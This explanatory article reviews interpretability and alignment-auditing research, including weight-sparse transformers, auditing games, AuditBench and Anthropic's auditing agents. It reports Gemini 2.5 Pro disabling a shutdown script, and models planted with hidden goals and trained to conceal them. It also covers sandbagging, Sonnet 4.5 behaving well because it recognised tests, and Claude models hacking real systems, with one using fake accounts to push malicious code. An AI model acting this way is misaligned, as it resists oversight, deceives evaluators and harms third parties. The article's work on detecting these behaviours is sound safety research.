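*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) came closer to full coverage by testing when each weight matters. The system sets a weight to zero and finds the words where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short program describing those places, for example "the word is 'import' or 'from'".

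To test the description, the system restores the weight only in the places it covers. This has to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else may undo at most 25%. A description also fails if it covers more than half the text, since otherwise "everywhere" would pass. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed, in a sample from each model:

| Model | On the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
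|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, and most of the apparent successes in ordinary models disappeared on repeated testing. The exact percentages are less certain. Replacing the language model that wrote the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

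Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the "great majority" of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this includes weights that are zero. In the Python model, about 9,900 of every 10,000 weights are zero. If 15 of the other 100 have reliable descriptions, 99.15% of all weights count as explained, even though 85 of the 100 that can have any effect are unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their short programs also can't express some ideas, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so the method may miss weights that have a simple explanation.

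### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's 2023 project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable without an autoencoder, even in models with trillions of parameters. For instance, the neuron that responds to cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

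Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. If this also holds for language models, researchers could label a network's own parts without worrying about what an autoencoder leaves out.

In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right if they are measuring different things. Someone might recognise what most neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

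Very small models allow a stricter test, because a complete explanation should at least be possible. In January 2026 researchers published AlgZoo, a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. AI may now be able to help interpret them. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes work by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, who found that GPT-6 Astra could read a network's weights as plain text and modify them. Willison then gave one of their examples to a much smaller model, which could also interpret the weights. A network has to be small for its weights to fit into a prompt, so these results don't show that the method would work on a leading language model.

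### Why some researchers want a full account

Olah's main argument is that developers can test for dangers they expect, but tests are less useful for "the things we didn't think to test for". A model might also behave well throughout training and testing, then pursue other goals once it can tell it is in real use. Software engineers catch some unexpected problems by reading code, and Olah wants auditors to be able to do the same with a network.

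In one small example of this, researchers studying CLIP, a model that links images and text, found neurons for religion, pregnancy, mental health and several other personal characteristics. Checks for bias had mostly focused on race and gender, so an auditor with a fixed list of questions could have missed these neurons.

To say that a model will never lie, one must rule out lying on every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the tests. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) suggests that a complete set of features might make this possible, because people could examine the features instead of the inputs. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

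In the same essay, Olah warns that people who begin with a particular question can easily find false support for their guess. Someone looking for a "dog detector" in an image model might think they have found one in a layer that only detects snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog very well. Olah argues that researchers can check such claims against a detailed understanding of the model's small parts.

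Gao also expects basic understanding to be useful later. Changes in AI may make a method stop working without warning, but researchers who know why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a running program directly and often reveals wrong assumptions they did not know they were making.

### Cost, gaps and trust

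The most obvious objection is the amount of computing and labor required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect to build or fully interpret a leading model this way. Each of the three circuits they studied closely also took a researcher about a day. If a day's work explained nine connections, as in the quotation-mark circuit, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would take about 4,400 working years. AI agents could do much of that work, but 10 million weights is tiny by current standards.

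Supporters reply that researchers may not have to study every part separately. Many features belong to families, such as neurons that detect the same curve at different angles, and Olah reports that using this regularity can simplify some early parts of image models by a factor of up to 50. Gao and colleagues also suggest giving up full coverage of a large model and building a sparse counterpart for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. That would take fewer resources, but it would no longer protect against dangers nobody had thought to include.

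A commenter on Gao's essay raises a harder objection, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of an advanced model in mind. Considering only the detail relevant to one question doesn't fully solve this, because being certain of the answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This is difficult in practice. If researchers remove one part of a network, for example, other parts may compensate and hide what it was doing. The commenter doubts that an answer that is well supported but not certain should still be called "ambitious".

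Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks that researchers can measure progress towards it and that the potential benefit justifies a long-term bet. Another commenter adds that less ambitious methods could become unreliable as developers use them. If developers keep changing a model until a warning sign disappears, they may only have taught it to hide the sign. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

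The model that writes the labels could be wrong or untrustworthy in the same ways as the model under study. Olah would prefer humans to do the analysis if possible, or at least to verify the important parts, but accepts that interpretability may have to rely on AI to keep up. In 2021 he also preferred a rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. By that standard, understanding the nine connections of the quotation-mark circuit is better than having 307,200 mostly inaccurate labels.

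Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a less hopeful view of exhaustive analysis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains that it has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

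## Automated search for specific problems in a neural network

Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind now starts with a question and tries the simplest method that might answer it. For example, the team asked why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model sometimes resisted shutdown. The researchers had given the model a series of maths problems and told it that asking for the next one would shut it down before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt included "please let us shut you down".

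The model's written reasoning suggested that it did this out of confusion rather than self-preservation, because it couldn't both solve all the problems and allow the shutdown. To test this, the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues explain that they stopped there, without using the more demanding methods that examine a network's internal activity.

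Their answer explains one behaviour in one setting and leaves almost the whole network undescribed. They could still check it, because it predicted what a particular change to the prompt would do.

### Hiding a goal for others to find

A hidden goal is harder to investigate because the model may conceal it, and researchers studying an ordinary model have no known answer to check their findings against. They therefore practise with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team or an AI agent tries to find it.

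*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, in which teams looked for a goal planted in a model. The goal was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. Marks and colleagues trained the model on made-up documents that described this behaviour, then trained it not to reveal its goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the goal.

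A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Four teams are also too few to show which tools helped. To get around both problems, Anthropic replaced the people with agents, which can start the same game from the beginning as often as researchers like.

### Thirteen per cent alone, 42% together

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents. The first, an investigator, can talk to a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, these tools led it to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed the guess by talking to the model.

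In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single automated investigator found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to settle on an early guess and stop considering others. During long investigations, it sometimes lost track of what it had learned, which human auditors rarely do. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

That is a large gain, but it falls short of what ten independent runs would suggest: if each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup>). A fuzzer needs only one successful run, because the crash shows which run it was, but here something has to pick the right answer from several plausible wrong ones. The runs may also not be independent, since investigators that start from the same place can get stuck on the same wrong idea. Both success rates may be somewhat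 too high, because Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent.

The second agent receives a description of a behaviour, such as agreeing with users too readily, and builds a test that measures how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent has hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, without being given a behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic also used it on Claude 4 before release and found behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into a state the company calls "spiritual bliss".

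### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning the 2025 game. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare such tools on many more models, and its results were less favourable to interpretability.

The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. Some of these appear in ordinary conversation, such as constant flattery. Others depend on the context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it:

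- To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it.
- To stop the model from admitting the behaviour, they first used an automated system to extract confessions, then rewrote those replies to remove anything revealing. The weaker method trained the model on the rewritten replies. The stronger one also used the original confessions as examples of what not to do.

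The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each set of tools had 16 runs on each of the 56 models. These are some of the results:

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
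| Chat and automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the same three techniques, without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques all get the model to write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text without any sign that this is a chat. In the second technique, it writes the next message a user might send. In the third, called prefilling, it continues a reply whose first words the investigator has supplied. None of these techniques requires access to the network's internals.

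These techniques helped only when a second model automatically wrote many varied prompts for them. Without that help, the investigator often used them badly or not at all. The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

The success rates are generous because nine wrong guesses out of ten are not penalized. In the 2025 DARPA final, by contrast, a machine lost points for inaccurate submissions. A developer with ten guesses about a real model and no answer key would have to investigate all of them.

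### Did it help to look inside?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or changed the model's internal activity. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

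Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any of the four types of model, but they helped with particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government gave it a topic to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 runs with automated prefilling, 15 with automated text completion, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activity in words.

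The investigator often had useful evidence but didn't reach the right answer. Another model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a good clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In a different case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

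Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available when they published, so a stronger investigator might make better use of the same features. But it might also learn more from plain questioning, so the comparison could still have the same result.

Questioning a model does not always reveal its problems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors could not identify these models with black-box access, meaning without seeing their internals. Sandbagging is especially hard to detect by questioning because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

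### Nothing as clear as a crash

The closest counterpart to a planted software bug is a backdoor. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of a photograph, and then gives an answer the attacker has chosen. From 2019, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran contests in finding backdoors through its TrojAI programme. Entrants received trained networks and had to identify the ones with a backdoor. Someone who finds the trigger can use it like a PoV to prove that the backdoor exists, since anyone can add the yellow square to other photographs and watch the answers change.

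Deception has no such proof. A model's false statement may be a mistake. Calling it a lie requires showing that the model had better information and was misleading the user on purpose, and the statement alone shows neither. A model can also deceive people without saying anything false.

Even a model's confession doesn't prove that it is misaligned. One of the AuditBench tools added a direction to the model's activity meant to make it more honest. The models then often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. This probably largely explains why steering toward honesty did so much worse than chat alone. Without planted problems to check the confessions against, it might have looked like the best tool because it produced so many of them.

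Planted answers therefore partly substitute for an oracle, because researchers can use them to measure how often a method is right. But they exist only for models that researchers have altered, and a developer can't tell whether a particular suspicion about a new model is true from the fact that a method finds 58% of planted behaviours.

Another substitute is to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests and found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate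 of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This is good evidence that the perfect score was misleading, but 8% isn't necessarily the model's true rate outside tests. Interfering with the activity might itself cause bad behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues call ruling this out a "core difficulty". They also mention that several of these directions completely stopped the model from remarking that it was in a test, but did not lead to blackmail, one of the behaviours the team was studying. So the result depends on the choice of direction, and the researchers can't simply choose the one that produces the most misbehaviour.

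The third option, the one that worked for Gemini, is to derive a prediction about behaviour and test it. Nanda and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than an explanation in terms of features and labels. It works best when the competing explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a model that resists shutdown because of conflicting instructions should stop resisting once the conflict is gone, while a model that is protecting itself might not.

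Researchers have agreed on how AI models behaved in some recent incidents, but not on why. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

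The company and the institute each investigated and found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the investigators disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising that they were in a test. They could not settle this from the conversations alone, because a model with better values and a model that recognises a test may write exactly the same thing.

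### Whether planted problems are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model further on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that this changes a small part of the model's internal activity in an easily interpreted way. An agent that compared the activity before and after this training could identify the subject much more accurately than agents that only questioned the model. A goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace, and auditors would have no earlier version of the model that lacked the goal to use for comparison.

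In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although all four types had the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type future models will resemble most. A tool that does well on one type may therefore be useless on a real model, or a real model may be harder to audit than any of the four types.

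Nanda and colleagues have a similar worry. They recommend testing methods on planted goals, but warn that artificial models can have odd features that don't occur elsewhere. For open-ended research, they prefer to study real behaviour in advanced models. For example, they looked through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some signs that the model recognised tests, as well as outbursts of apparent frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading".

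Software contests face the same problem, but the systems in the 2025 final also proved the existence of flaws that nobody had planted. Auditors of neural networks have found unplanted behaviours too. Counting how many of these were real problems is harder than counting software flaws, because people have to judge whether each behaviour was unintended and whether it matters.

### The fourth incident

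A search of Anthropic's own records shows that even a large investigation can easily miss something. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

To find these incidents, the company had an agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January.

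Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

The second search was much more convincing than the first because it covered far more material and found all four known incidents, which suggested that the method worked. But four incidents is a small test, and Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the first scan had set aside. The question was also unusually easy to define, since breaking into a real system leaves evidence in the transcript. A search for hidden goals would have no comparable sign, and even a perfect review of past transcripts would not show what a model might do in a new situation.

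### From finding problems to ruling them out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much broader claim. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious problem that affects their behaviour in general and that nobody has noticed.

The report supports this with four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such a problem "unlikely". Experience with deliberately harmful training methods and an examination of the methods actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For instance, if models behave well because they recognise tests, both the latest assessment and the favourable experience with earlier models would be weaker evidence. The report acknowledges that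 models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that there may be problems that appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They took on the work before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and did not have the level of access that the update describes. METR expects later reviews to be done under different terms.

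Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback. Still, although reviewers who have only a report can point out weak steps in its argument, they can't search the models for a problem that the company missed.

Anthropic's agents, transcript searches and tests had found many real problems by then. Each discovery justified a more specific conclusion about one kind of behaviour, but did not show that the remaining behaviour was safe. If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the case for safety will weaken as the models improve, even if the audits keep finding problems at the same rate.

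### The pragmatic case

Nanda and colleagues argue that their approach is the best way for most interpretability researchers to reduce the risks from advanced AI, especially if the work has to be useful within about ten years. They do not claim that it can rule out every problem.

Their argument comes partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 working on. They had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's activity. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say how low the error had to be for the features to become useful. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they had expected classifiers based on a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also failed to beat the single pair of prompts that Lindsey's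 team used on Sonnet 4.5.

The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task" for each project, a test on today's models that measures progress toward a more distant research goal. For example, someone who wants to find hidden goals in future models could try to find planted ones in current models. Researchers should try easy methods first, such as prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only where these fail.

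They also believe that partial understanding is often enough. Lindsey's team understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5 but still discovered that its perfect score was misleading. In a summary of a July 2025 interview, Wiblin reports Nanda's view that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. This is reasonable if the gaps are more or less random, but much less reassuring if a model's most dangerous concepts are also the hardest to detect.

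One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by naming a practical result it would achieve within ten years. Nanda and colleagues allow some work of this kind. They describe ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, and encourage researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that confirms their findings. This only partly answers the objection, because Newton and Darwin needed much longer.

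Proxy tasks can also be misleading. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test in which models write out their intention to lie, but miss every lie from a model that plans more carefully. They recommend regularly looking for ways success at the proxy task could differ from success at the real goal.

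*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that the approach will gradually lead researchers away from understanding models. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that only ask the model questions. If researchers compare the two, they will keep the interpretability methods that improve a score, whether or not those methods explain anything. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the scores.

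Nanda and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Their main example is the auditing game from Marks and colleagues, which they say is about whether researchers can understand what is happening inside a model. AuditBench makes that example less convincing, because its most successful investigator found hidden behaviours by having the model complete pieces of text, which did not require learning anything about how the network produced those behaviours.
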